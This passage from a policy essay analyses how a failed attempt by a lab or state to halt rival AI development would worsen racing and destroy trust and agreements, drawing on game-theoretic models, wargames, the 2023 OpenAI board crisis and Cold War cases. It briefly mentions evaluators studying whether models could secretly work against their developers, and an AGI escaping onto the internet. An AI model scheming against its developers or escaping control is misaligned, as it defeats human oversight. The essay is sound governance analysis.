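The leader can raise its safety up to Δ/e without tempting the follower to overtake. Since safety cannot exceed 1, the leader's level is Δ/e or 1, whichever is smaller. Armstrong and colleagues give the same result for teams with full information.

With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6. If it chose 0.8 instead, the follower could overtake it with a safety level of almost 0.5, which is worth more to the follower than the 0.4 it would get from letting the leader win. If a failed attempt to stop the follower raises enmity to 0.9, the leader's safety falls to 0.33 and the chance of disaster rises from 40 to 67 per cent. The leader would then need a lead of 0.54, nearly twice what it had, to get back to a safety level of 0.6. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured enmity between laboratories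 or states. The model shows only the direction of the effect and how large it could be.

Armstrong and his co-authors assume that all teams feel the same enmity, but their derivation uses only the follower's. If the leader attacks a team behind it and fails, the victim's anger limits how careful the leader can be without losing its lead. A laboratory that attacked its competitors because it cared more about safety than they did might then have to cut its own precautions to stay ahead.

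The attack may also change the lead. If it sets the follower back and the lead grows from 0.3 to 0.4, safety at the higher enmity of 0.9 is 0.44, still lower than before the attack. If the lead grows to 0.9, the leader can choose complete safety, which is roughly what defenders of drastic action hope for. The danger is greatest when the follower attacks the leader and only partly succeeds. If the lead shrinks to 0.1, the leader's safety drops to 0.11.

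Removing competitors lowers the risk, which counts in the attacker's favour, but the benefit can depend on whether the losses are permanent. With μ set at 1 and results averaged over all the leads that chance might produce, the model gives a 67 per cent chance of disaster for five teams with enmity of 0.5. If an attempt permanently knocks out three teams and leaves the other two with enmity of 0.9, the chance falls slightly, to 63 per cent. But if the three rebuild and rejoin the race with the same enmity as the others, it rises to 81 per cent.

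In the model, teams are safest when nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own, and learning more can make the race more dangerous. The secrecy that follows an attack would probably not help much, though, because a team that goes into hiding still knows its own strength. With two teams, μ at 1 and enmity at 0.9, the chance of disaster is 44 per cent if neither team knows any capabilities, 65 per cent if each knows only its own, and 63 per cent if each knows both. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can get in the way of building trust.

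The model leaves out enmity above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to its rival's victory. Governments rarely think that way in peacetime, but some might after an attack that killed their citizens. The model also treats the race as a single choice, so it can't show a rival calming down over several years.

### Whether shared danger slows a race

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) argues that once a race has begun, fear of an uncontrolled AI doesn't hold rivals back, even if such an AI would harm everybody. In Tan's model, two states decide whether to deploy AGI. The first to deploy pays a cost I. With probability π the AI is safe and that state wins a prize V, of which the other state gets little or nothing. With probability 1 − π there is a catastrophe, and both states lose D.

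If π is 0.8, V is 30, I is 10, D is 100 and the winner takes everything, deploying first is worth 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 100 − 10 = −6, and coming second is worth −0.2 × 100 = −20. Going first is better by 14. If the catastrophe does twice as much damage, the payoffs fall to −26 and −40, but the difference is still 14 because the catastrophe harms both states equally. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of prizes for which a state will deploy even though it expects to lose by doing so. With the original numbers, this range runs from 12.5 to 37.5, and doubling D raises the upper limit to 62.5.

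The pressure is greater if each state thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's. Suppose a state gives its own system an 80 per cent chance of being safe but its rival's only 70 per cent. With D at 100, coming second is now worth −30, and going first is better by 24. With D at 200, going first is better by 34. The more a state fears a catastrophe, the more it wants to be the one that deploys. Tan calls this the saviour's trap. People who try to end AI risk by force already believe that their rivals are careless, and after a failed attempt the rivals would have good reason to believe the same of them.

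Tan expects that a limited AI disaster would not slow the race by itself, and might speed it up if each side trusted only its own precautions. A failed unilateral attempt that used AI could be such a disaster. The victims might agree that AI is dangerous and still conclude that they quickly need a better AI.

The weak point in this argument is Tan's assumption that if one state waits, its rival will deploy, so the waiting state still faces the risk of catastrophe. If neither state deployed, both would get 0, which is better than −6 and much better than −20. Each would then choose to wait if it trusted the other to wait. Three RAND researchers, Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon, found that cooperation can be stable when the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first, and Root's sabotage game allows cooperation for a similar reason. Tan attributes the difference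 to timing, since the RAND researchers describe the choice before a race begins and he describes a race already under way. A failed attempt could move two states from the first situation to the second, because neither would then expect the other to hold back.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2024), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, also treats the problem as one of trust. They argue that the beliefs that make a race to superintelligence attractive also make it self-defeating, because a bid for decisive power could start a war and hurrying raises the risk of losing control of the AI. A state that holds those beliefs should prefer mutual restraint if it is confident that its rival will hold back too. The states Tan describes also prefer mutual restraint, but they lack that confidence. Tan's assumption that trust is missing is more realistic for a state recovering from an attack, at least for the first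 few years.

Rendall and colleagues argue that a race leaves less time to work on alignment and draws money and people away from safety research. It also hinders cooperation between American and Chinese researchers. Racing states keep secrets, which gives the public less chance to debate the risks, and programmers may loosen restraints to keep up. The paper cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research projects in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. An attacker that disabled only the largest projects could therefore leave a more careless one in the lead.

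Rendall and his co-authors argue that China is not yet racing, because it has shown neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and its leaders do not publicly talk as if they were trying to reach superintelligence first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who holds that people linked to the United States constructed almost the whole story of a Chinese race for dominance. A secret programme would show few outward signs, so this evidence is far from conclusive. But if they are right, China could still choose caution, and they worry that American talk of a race might be enough to make it start racing. A physical attack would give it a much stronger reason to do so.

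An attack that delayed everyone by a year could make the world safer if researchers spent that year on safety. In Tan's model, the chance that an AI is safe rises with the length of safety research, but at a slowing rate. With an invented but reasonable setting, the chance is 63 per cent after two years of research, 78 per cent after three and 86 per cent after four. The benefit would disappear if rivals made up the lost time, and the attack would make the world less safe if it alarmed them into finishing early. An attack that destroyed computers would also interrupt safety research, which needs access to advanced models.

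### What players did in 43 games

Games show what people do when they are short of time and suspicious of one another, whereas models are built on the assumption that players calculate. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise in which teams play the American and Chinese governments and companies such as Microsoft and Tencent. The teams invest in research, spy on each other, make deals and try to reach "radically transformative AI", the game's most advanced level of technology. The sessions took place between September 2020 and July 2024 and lasted almost 200 hours in all.

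The companies raced each other in nearly every game in which research was public. Company teams told governments how important safety was and then put most of their resources into capabilities, often leaving safety work until the very end. When a team was ready to deploy its most advanced AI, the organisers almost always offered it the option to wait because of safety concerns. No team chose to wait, although many of the players knew a good deal about AI risk.

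Players also attacked each other to stop a rival from winning. In quite a few games, the side in second place, usually a government allied with one of its own companies, attacked as the leader approached the final technology. For example, China and Tencent might launch a joint cyber operation to halt Alphabet's project, or to be ready to steal the technology if the project succeeded. Chip supply disruptions slowed AI development but did not stop it, and made players more mistrustful. In about a third of the most recent games, chips were the main reason for China's actions towards Taiwan. China sometimes seized the island's chip factories, which set Western companies back significantly.

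According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, military conflict never improved a game's outcome. It killed people, destroyed data centres, and led to the loss of expertise and safety research. It also gave the surviving teams a strong reason to deploy quickly. This is the closest thing to direct evidence that attacks make rivals less careful. Unlike the formal models, it also suggests that a team can become less careful after an attack without being motivated by hatred. A team that has lost its safety researchers and expects another attack may cut corners because it has no time.

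This evidence is weaker than the number of games suggests. The findings are the recollections of the three people who ran the sessions, and they had written records for only 17 of the 43 games. They did not count how often attacks failed or compare games that had attacks with games that did not. The designers also built the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, which makes racing a less surprising result. The players had a few hours to win and nothing at stake afterwards, so they risked only a bad roll of the dice by deploying an unsafe AI.

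Real companies have sometimes been more cautious than the players, as when OpenAI paused training in September 2026, but OpenAI was not under attack at the time. A laboratory that paused after an attack would give the attacker some of the delay it wanted, and its managers would have to explain that to investors and perhaps to a government that was by then paying for the work.

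## Loss of trust and the damage to agreements

In most of the models of racing and sabotage, restraint survives only if each side expects the other to hold back. An attempt to shut rivals down would weaken that expectation. Andrew Critch argued in 2022 that the damage starts much earlier, when an institution adopts a plan to do so.

### What the intention alone does

Critch was writing about projects that plan to shut down their rivals by force. He defined force broadly to include hacking competitors and destroying their data, releasing tiny robots that wreck hardware without hurting anyone, flooding the media with machine-written campaigns against a rival, and making threats after demonstrating a frightening capability. He said he had met at least a dozen people who seriously favoured something like this, and more who joked about it without making clear whether they meant it.

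Such a project has to recruit people who can tolerate a hostile stance towards the rest of the world. Critch expected those people to be bad at working in good faith with neighbouring institutions, which would then stop wanting to help them. He also expected distrust inside the team. An "us against the world" attitude is hard to keep up as an organisation grows, because colleagues no longer all know each other and some leave for other employers. A new recruit who voices an ordinary outside opinion may look like someone who will betray the plan, so colleagues start to distrust one another. If the team does eventually get a powerful AI, its members will have spent years waiting to use it. They will feel pressure to act before a competitor can stop them or prepare a defence, which is a bad state of mind for deciding whether the AI is safe.

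Staff move between laboratories and talk, so a rival may well learn that the project is willing to break into its property. The rival's employees might fear for their safety, since an attack on hardware can go wrong and hurt people. Critch thought this fear would make rivals more desperate, more inclined to see the contest as winner-takes-all, and more willing to take risks.

He thought humanity should develop tools to disable hardware in an emergency, for example if an AGI escaped onto the internet, but that AGI developers should not be the ones planning to build them.

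These are predictions, and Critch gave no example of a laboratory that had such a plan and suffered for it. One person who replied to him doubted the claim about racing in particular, because laboratories already have more than enough reasons to race. The events of 2026 support that doubt, since the leading companies were racing hard, as many of their employees said, although no one had shown that any of them planned to attack the others. Suspecting a rival of such a plan would therefore probably not make them race much faster. It could do more to discourage them from sharing information or accepting common limits, because they have far fewer reasons to do those things than to race.

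Another reply proposed that well-meaning teams agree that the first of them to get the power to stop everyone else should use it. People who want power for themselves would use it anyway, and well-meaning teams would have no reason to race one another, since each should be equally happy for any of them to win. This works only if the teams can tell which others are well-meaning. A team that trusts the wrong team lets a would-be ruler get that power first, so each has a reason to rely on itself.

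### When the plan becomes public

While the plan stays secret, it mostly harms the plotters themselves. They lose some collaborators, get on badly with each other and make worse decisions. Exposure harms many more people. A rival that had heard a rumour from a former employee now has a document, and knows that every other rival has read it too. Each rival has to consider how the others will respond, as well as what the plotters might do next. A company that would have ignored the rumour may take precautions only because it expects its competitors to.

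Some of the harm falls on people who had nothing to do with the plan. Many researchers believe that AI could kill everyone, but very few of them want to attack a data centre. An outsider who learns that one laboratory went from that belief to wanting an attack can't easily tell who else has. Safety teams at other companies, and the outside groups that evaluate models, use much the same arguments as the plotters and often hire from the same circles. They could lose access or influence because of a plan they would have opposed.

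Failure is worse for the plotters than exposure alone, and it leaves them needing a great deal of cooperation, whereas complete success would have left them needing very little. Their rivals are still working, and agreement is the only peaceful way left to slow them down. The plotters have to seek that agreement from the people they have just attacked.

Critics of Critch's essay objected that publicising these intentions also does harm. If other institutions feel alienated when they learn that some safety advocates want to shut them down, an essay telling them so will alienate more of them. One reader disliked the word "intentions" because it suggested to him that people trying to prevent human extinction were up to something wicked. He would have preferred to talk of misguided plans, and he thought the community needed neutral terms so that it could discuss hard questions without provoking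 outsiders.

The objection has some force, since a public argument about sabotage gives suspicious readers something to quote. But it rests on Critch's main premise, that knowledge of the plan damages trust, and its only remedy is silence, which works badly if staff talk. A government that discovers a plan for itself will wonder what else people have hidden from it. If it has already seen safety advocates argue against such plans in public, it has at least some evidence that they do not all think alike.

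### How one act changes what others believe

Observers of a failed attempt will want to know whether the attacker sought only safety or was trying to dominate. Suppose that beforehand they thought it 70 per cent likely that a certain laboratory sought only safety and 30 per cent likely that it sought dominance. They also think that a laboratory seeking only safety would make such an attempt with a probability of 10 per cent, and one seeking dominance with a probability of 50 per cent. If the laboratory then makes the attempt, the probability that it sought only safety falls to about 32 per cent.

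Imagine 1,000 laboratories that look like this one. Of the 700 that seek only safety, 70 attack. Of the 300 that seek dominance, 150 attack. That makes 220 attackers, of which 70 seek only safety, so the observers' belief falls from 70 per cent to about 32:

0.7 × 0.1 ÷ (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.07 ÷ 0.22 ≈ 0.32

The figures are made up, and only the ratio between 10 and 50 per cent affects the answer. Probabilities of 2 and 10 per cent would give the same result. The laboratory loses trust because observers think the act is five times as likely from a laboratory that seeks dominance as from one that seeks safety. A leaked memo that managers had debated but never approved would be weaker evidence. If observers thought a safety-seeking laboratory 30 per cent likely to have written one, and a dominance-seeking laboratory 50 per cent likely, their belief that the laboratory sought safety would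 fall only to 58 per cent.

The result also depends on how confident observers were before the attack that the motive was safety. With the original probabilities, someone who begins at 90 per cent ends at 64 per cent, and someone who begins at 50 per cent ends at 17 per cent. Observers must begin above 83 per cent to still think safety the more likely motive after the attack.

Seventy per cent may already be too high. The essay *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* describes commentators who think the companies issue warnings to raise their stock prices, or to persuade governments to ban all but a few well-connected firms. It answers that many equally worried experts have no tie to a big AI company, and that the companies' leaders were giving the same warnings before they had companies. That is a good reply, but plenty of people will not accept it. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed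 out that technology companies often say one thing and pay lobbyists to do the opposite, and cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits, Axios reported. Anyone who already thinks that way would easily believe that an attack on rivals was an attempt to capture the market.

### From lower trust to no agreement

The political scientist Andrew Kydd used games of trust to study the Cold War in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). In a simple game of this kind, two parties have agreed to limit their AI development, and each must decide whether to keep to the agreement. These are the payoffs to a party that seeks only safety:

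| | Partner keeps the agreement | Partner breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| You keep the agreement | 3 | 0 |
| You break it | 2 | 1 |

The best result is for both sides to keep the agreement. Cheating an honest partner scores only 2, since the cheater would then be building a dangerous system faster than it thinks wise. The worst result is to slow down while the partner races ahead. In the first column, a party that seeks dominance would instead assign 3 to cheating an honest partner and 2 to mutual restraint, so it breaks the agreement whatever the other side does.

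Your trust, t, is the probability you assign to your partner seeking only safety and therefore keeping its word. Keeping the agreement is worth 3t to you, and breaking it is worth 2t + (1 − t), or 1 + t. Keeping it is better when 3t is greater than 1 + t, which is when t is above one-half.

If you think there is a 70 per cent chance that the other side will comply, keeping the agreement is worth 2.1 and breaking it 1.7, so you sign and comply. After the other side's failed attempt, you put that chance at 32 per cent, and keeping the agreement is worth about 0.95 and breaking it about 1.32. The attacker can work out that you no longer trust it, so it has no reason to comply either, and the agreement becomes impossible even if you both want only safety.

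The real position is probably worse, because an actor that seeks only safety may still be unreliable. If it attacked once because it sincerely believed its rivals would kill everybody, it might break a treaty for the same reason. If half of such actors would do so, the chance that this one keeps its word is 16 per cent rather than 32. An attacker that convinces everyone of its good motives must therefore still convince them that it will keep its agreements, and its sincerity may even alarm people who think its judgement is poor.

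Agreements among several parties are even more fragile. Suppose five laboratories agree to slow down, a single cheat would ruin the agreement, and each laboratory thinks each of the others is 85 per cent likely to comply. The chance that all four others comply is 0.85⁴, or 52 per cent, which is just enough to make taking part worthwhile. If one laboratory attacks the others and trust in it drops to 32 per cent, that chance falls to about 20 per cent, and no laboratory has a reason to take part. The others could exclude the attacker, which would raise the chance to 61 per cent, but they would then be slowing down while a laboratory that had attacked them carried on.

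The game leaves out much of what real negotiators would use. Inspection can replace some of the missing trust, although an attack also gives governments a reason to keep inspectors out, and a party can try to win back trust by conceding something it values. But the threshold explains why a loss of trust can look harmless for a while and then suddenly end an agreement. In this game, cooperation continues unchanged as trust falls from 90 per cent to 60, but stops when it falls further to 45.

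### The cooperation that existed in late 2026

By the end of 2026 there was no agreement to limit frontier AI, but several efforts toward one had begun. In July employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI development. An early version had 1,171 signatories, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The total later passed 1,200, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

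The letter is not binding. It asks for the option to slow down, and its signatories say that competitive pressure keeps any company or country from slowing down alone. Its value is that it shows competitors' senior staff that they share a worry, which makes each side more confident that the other would comply with an agreement if one existed. This effect could easily reverse. If managers at one signatory's laboratory turned out to have been preparing an attack while the rest signed in good faith, the rest would look to their own shareholders as if they had been fooled.

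Antitrust law is another obstacle. A promise between competitors to slow development can look like a cartel restricting output, and existing exemptions from American antitrust law offer only partial protection, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. The law firm suggests the companies may need government involvement or new legislation. Congress would be less willing to exempt safety agreements from antitrust law after one company had cited safety as its reason for trying to destroy its competitors.

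Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that in November OpenAI published data on how the perplexity of its models had improved over time, urged other companies to do the same, and proposed using perplexity as a pacing measure. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a falling figure shows progress from one model to the next. Rivals could use these figures to check whether everyone was really slowing down, but a laboratory that feared an attack would probably stop publishing them.

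The most concrete cooperation was over outside evaluators. In September Amodei promised to give independent assessors employee-level access, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a team from METR had started work. Six METR staff have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' design. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access so far, and those in the lowest of its three tiers need its permission to publish.

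OpenAI's arrangement is weaker. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Apollo is sending six people for four months to study, among other things, whether models could secretly work against their developers. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo may publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme, since nobody had forced OpenAI to start it, but concluded that it did not meet Altman's promise. OpenAI can choose which staff Apollo speaks to and withhold information on security or intellectual property grounds, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

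One researcher complained that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal messages, and three safety employees it had fired said they feared the company was retreating from its pledge, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments existed yet and that it expected to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

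METR assesses both Anthropic and OpenAI. If one company were caught preparing to disable the other, the intended victim would want to know whether anything METR's staff had seen on its premises had reached the other company, even if METR had done nothing wrong. Its security team would probably want the evaluators to leave that day. OpenAI already restricts its assessors even without such an incident, so excluding them would be a small further step.

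Cooperation between the United States and China was newer and vaguer. After Trump and Xi met in Washington in September, both governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. But the White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", and the Chinese State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The governments then set the next round for 27 November, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026).

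Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks included the promise, and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that China's account described no specific safety mechanism. At the summit, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that might stifle the technology. His Commerce Department had tightened the limits on China's access to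 advanced chips three days earlier.

In early December the two governments had still not said whether the incident channel was working, according to Hà Nội Mới's *MI6 đề xuất lập đường dây nóng về AI với Trung Quốc*. By then Blaise Metreweli, head of the British intelligence service MI6, was urging Western countries to set up an AI hotline with China. She argued that if essential services failed in several countries at once, a government might mistake a technical fault for a deliberate attack.

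A hotline can keep an accident from being mistaken for a deliberate act only if the other side might believe the caller. If one state sabotages the other's training run, passes it off as a fault, and is found out, the other side will have good reason to doubt its officials the next time they call to say something was an accident, even if they are telling the truth. Because the hotline has no record of honest calls, a single lie could make it useless.

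A failed attempt would damage what little cooperation existed in December 2026 and also stop it from growing into anything stronger. The arrangements were months old at that point and still changing.

### The OpenAI board crisis of November 2023

The OpenAI board's attempt to remove Altman is the closest real example of a small group acting suddenly and losing. On 17 November 2023 four directors dismissed him, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no details. Within days more than 700 of roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. One of the four directors, the company's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, said he regretted his part and signed the letter too. Altman was back by 22 November. Sutskever and two of the other directors who had voted against Altman, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, left the board.

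The directors' motives are still disputed. Many journalists and investors assumed that they had acted out of fear of AI, partly because Toner and McCauley had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good it can and includes many people worried about AI risk. Emmett Shear, who ran the company for a few days before Altman returned, said that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. In March 2024, OpenAI reported that the law firm WilmerHale had reviewed the episode and attributed it to a breakdown of trust, not to concern about product safety or the pace of development. In May, Toner said that Altman had repeatedly misled the board, including about the company's safety processes.

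The reputation of safety-minded governance suffered anyway. The investor Vinod Khosla, an early backer of OpenAI, publicly blamed the directors' "religion" of effective altruism. OpenAI had given a nonprofit board the power to overrule commercial interests for its mission, and the first dramatic use of that power made the arrangement look reckless and ineffective. The directors explained so little that their opponents could supply a motive for them. A laboratory that said nothing after a failed attack, on its lawyers' advice, would have the same problem.

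It is harder to show that the crisis made OpenAI less careful. In December 2023 the company published its Preparedness Framework, which set rules for handling dangerous capabilities and allowed the board to reverse management's decisions. Sutskever and Jan Leike, who together led the team working on how to control superintelligence, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The crisis may have contributed to that, but commercial pressure was growing anyway.

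The comparison with a failed attempt is limited. The directors had the legal power to dismiss their chief executive, attacked no rival, and destroyed nothing, which is why everyone could go back to work within a week. If they had destroyed a competitor's data centres, an apology and a new board would not have restored the old arrangement. Writing in *The Economist* in May 2024, Toner and McCauley concluded from the dispute that AI companies could not be trusted to govern themselves and that governments had to step in.

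## What can limit the backlash or turn it into cooperation

An attack on a programme that a government values highly doesn't always lead to escalation. Syria did not retaliate when Israel destroyed its secret nuclear reactor in 2007, and the United States and the Soviet Union signed two agreements within a year of nearly going to war over Cuba. Neither case was a failed attempt to end a danger for good, since Israel's raid succeeded and the superpowers stepped back before a war began. But both show what has helped governments avoid a fight, and an attacker whose plan had failed would need similar help.

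### Israel's silence about the Syrian reactor

In March 2007 Israeli intelligence obtained photographs from inside a building at al-Kibar, in eastern Syria. They showed a nearly finished nuclear reactor, built with North Korean help and similar to the one that made plutonium for North Korea's bombs. Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. American intelligence agencies were confident that the building held a reactor, but they had found no plant for extracting plutonium and had little confidence that Syria had a weapons programme. Bush therefore preferred diplomatic pressure. Israeli jets destroyed the reactor on 6 September.

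Israel's government then said nothing, and its military censors kept the country's journalists from reporting what the planes had hit. In his memoir *Decision Points*, Bush recalled offering to reveal the operation. Olmert wanted total secrecy, because publicity might force Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, to retaliate. Assad also had something to hide, since Syria had not told international inspectors about the reactor. Syrian officials announced that Israeli planes had dropped munitions on empty land, and Assad later said they had hit an unused military building. Syria cleared away the wreckage and built a new building on the site.

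The United States published its intelligence in April 2008, after the moment for retaliation had passed. A month later, Israel and Syria announced they were holding indirect peace talks through Turkey. Israel did not officially admit to the raid until March 2018.

Silence worked partly because the raid destroyed Syria's only reactor, so Syria had nothing left to defend and no reason to expect another raid on the same programme. Syria was also much weaker than Israel. Silence did not make Syria more open. Syria let inspectors visit the site once, in June 2008, and refused their requests to return.

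### From the Cuban crisis to the test ban

A failed attack helped cause the Cuban missile crisis. In April 1961 about 1,400 Cuban exiles, trained by the CIA, landed at the Bay of Pigs to overthrow Fidel Castro, and Cuban forces defeated them within three days. The CIA continued to sabotage Cuba's economy. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, later said he had sent nuclear missiles to the island to prevent another invasion, although he also wanted to make up for the American lead in long-range missiles.

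An American spy plane photographed the missile sites in October 1962, and President Kennedy ordered a naval blockade. On 27 October a Soviet crew shot down an American plane over Cuba, killing the pilot. The same day, American warships dropped small explosive charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Khrushchev agreed the next day to withdraw the missiles. In return, Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and secretly promised to remove American missiles from Turkey, which he did by the following April.

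Both leaders had seen how easily they could lose control, and how slowly they communicated. American officials had needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one of Khrushchev's most important messages. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct teletype link, the "hotline". In August they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on how many inspections to allow. The treaty was possible because each side could detect the forbidden tests from outside the other's territory.

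The fright of the Cuban missile crisis did not end the arms race. The Soviet Union built intercontinental missiles so quickly that it had more than the United States by the early 1970s. China refused to sign the test ban and exploded its first bomb in October 1964. The Bay of Pigs is also a warning, because cooperation came only after the victim of the failed attack responded with an escalation that nearly caused a nuclear war.

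### Which of these conditions would hold for AI

Some kinds of attack on AI would be deniable. A company that found its training run corrupted might tell only its government, to avoid alarming investors, and the government could then choose to do nothing. An attack on a large data centre could be harder to hide than the one on the Syrian reactor, because nobody depended on the reactor, while millions of people may notice when a data centre fails. An attacker can stay silent about a single raid, but stopping all rivals for good takes repeated attacks or a public threat of them. Assad also had a forbidden reactor to hide, whereas a laboratory training a large model is usually doing nothing illegal, so it has less reason to keep the attack secret.

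A failed attack may well destroy little, but that would reduce the backlash less than one might expect, because a government that discovers the plan will respond partly to what the attacker meant to do. It will also still have a programme to protect, unlike Syria.

Shared fear is the condition a failed attack would be least likely to create by itself. Kennedy and Khrushchev feared the same war, but a government whose laboratories had been attacked would mainly fear the attacker. Shared fear would be more likely if sabotage damaged an AI system's safeguards and the system then harmed both countries, or if the two countries came close to war and recognised how it had happened. In Root's model, too, the risks that favour cooperation are those both countries face.

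The channels available during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 were slow, but leaders used them to make offers they could not make in public. In early December 2026, it was still unclear whether the new channel between the United States and China for AI incidents worked, so a government could not count on it to explain an attack.

Nuclear weapons might also give the victim time to think. James Fearon, a political scientist, argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that even AGI is unlikely to give a country high confidence that it could disarm a well-prepared nuclear power. Decoys, mobile launchers and submarines make success too uncertain, and nobody could test the attack beforehand. A government that believed this could lose a large part of its AI programme without fearing conquest. Fearon adds that frequent hacking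 may discourage complicated operations, because commanders can't tell whether an enemy has tampered with their systems. But Karl Mueller points out in the same volume that leaders act on what they believe about AI. A government convinced that its nuclear forces were about to become useless would not be reassured by Fearon's argument.

### Warnings, distance and limits

Mueller groups the ways of averting an attack on AI projects into three: making the attack unlikely to work, threatening to retaliate, and making peace more attractive through openness or shared technology. Threats are least useful against attacks that the attacker can deny. He also notes that China's leaders may not want to stop American AI, since they could let American companies do the expensive research and then copy it. If so, China would need less reassurance from the United States than much of the debate assumes.

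Agreed warnings and escalation steps, which are part of the MAIM proposal, would help the victim judge how serious an attack was. Suppose two governments have told each other that they will respond to a forbidden training run first with a protest, then by sabotaging that run, and only then by attacking the data centre. A government that finds its run corrupted can then see the sabotage as a limited step with a known cause. This works only while the attacker follows the steps. Someone trying to end all rival AI development would skip most of them, and would give no warning because the plan depends on surprise. After the attempt failed, the victim would have little reason to believe what the attacker said next about how far it meant to go.

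Placing data centres away from cities would reduce deaths from a physical attack, and so reduce public demand for revenge. It would not prevent deaths from a cyberattack that spread to hospitals. It would also remove one reason not to attack, since leaders who would never bomb a suburb might bomb an isolated building in a desert. Many existing data centres are in populous areas such as northern Virginia, and moving them would take years.

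### Demonstrated restraint by the leading state

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it became able to. A rival that believed this would have less reason to attack American AI before it was ready. They suggest several measures that would need no major technical breakthrough, or at least could begin soon:

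| Measure | How it would reassure a rival | Where it could break |
|---|---|---|
| Regular diplomacy | Officials explain their aims and learn whether the rival believes them | Such promises cost nothing to make |
| Respect for sovereignty in the rules that AI systems follow | The systems would refuse to help overthrow another state | Users often get round such rules, and anyone who has the model can cheaply retrain it |
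| Chips that enforce limits on what AI can do | AI systems would lack the most threatening abilities | The technology may take years, and ordinary research could still lead to weapons |
| Cautious appointments | Officials' careers show that they respect other states | Officials leave, and power may change them |
| More oversight of secret weapons programmes | More members of Congress would know about weapons developed with AI | The reform could suggest that such weapons are coming |
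| More congressional control over the use of force | A president would find it harder to launch a surprise attack alone | A short attack by machines might not meet the legal definition of armed conflict |

Patell and Guest think no single measure would be enough, but several together might be. They identify two general problems. AI could make a country so powerful that the penalty for breaking a promise no longer matters to it, and the country's intentions could change as it gains power.

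In their model, an aggressive state keeps its promise only if it would lose at least as much by breaking it as it would gain from domination. If it would gain 50 from domination and lose 10 from a ruined reputation, it comes out 40 ahead by breaking its word. Spending money now to show good faith doesn't solve this. An aggressive state has even more reason than a peaceful one to avoid being attacked before its AI is ready, so it will spend the same amount and wait.

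The model also shows how much doubt a rival can tolerate. Let p be the probability that a peaceful state turns aggressive, c the cost of war to the rival, and V the cost to the rival of being dominated. The rival refrains from attacking only if

pV ≤ c, or in other words p ≤ c/V.

If the rival rates the harm from war at 20 and the harm from being dominated at 100, it will hold back from war as long as it puts the chance of being dominated at 20 per cent or less. These numbers are invented, but a failed attack by the leading state would sharply raise the rival's estimate of that chance. The rival could then prefer war even if it accepted that the attacker's present leaders had given up.

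Patell and Guest also describe more speculative arrangements that rely less on good intentions. The United States could keep a large share of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy them. A sufficiently powerful America might take the chips back by force, but it would have to attack the host and its main target at the same time. Such a deposit would also shrink relative to a growing economy. If it were worth 5 per cent of today's economy, it would be only half a per cent of an economy ten times as large.

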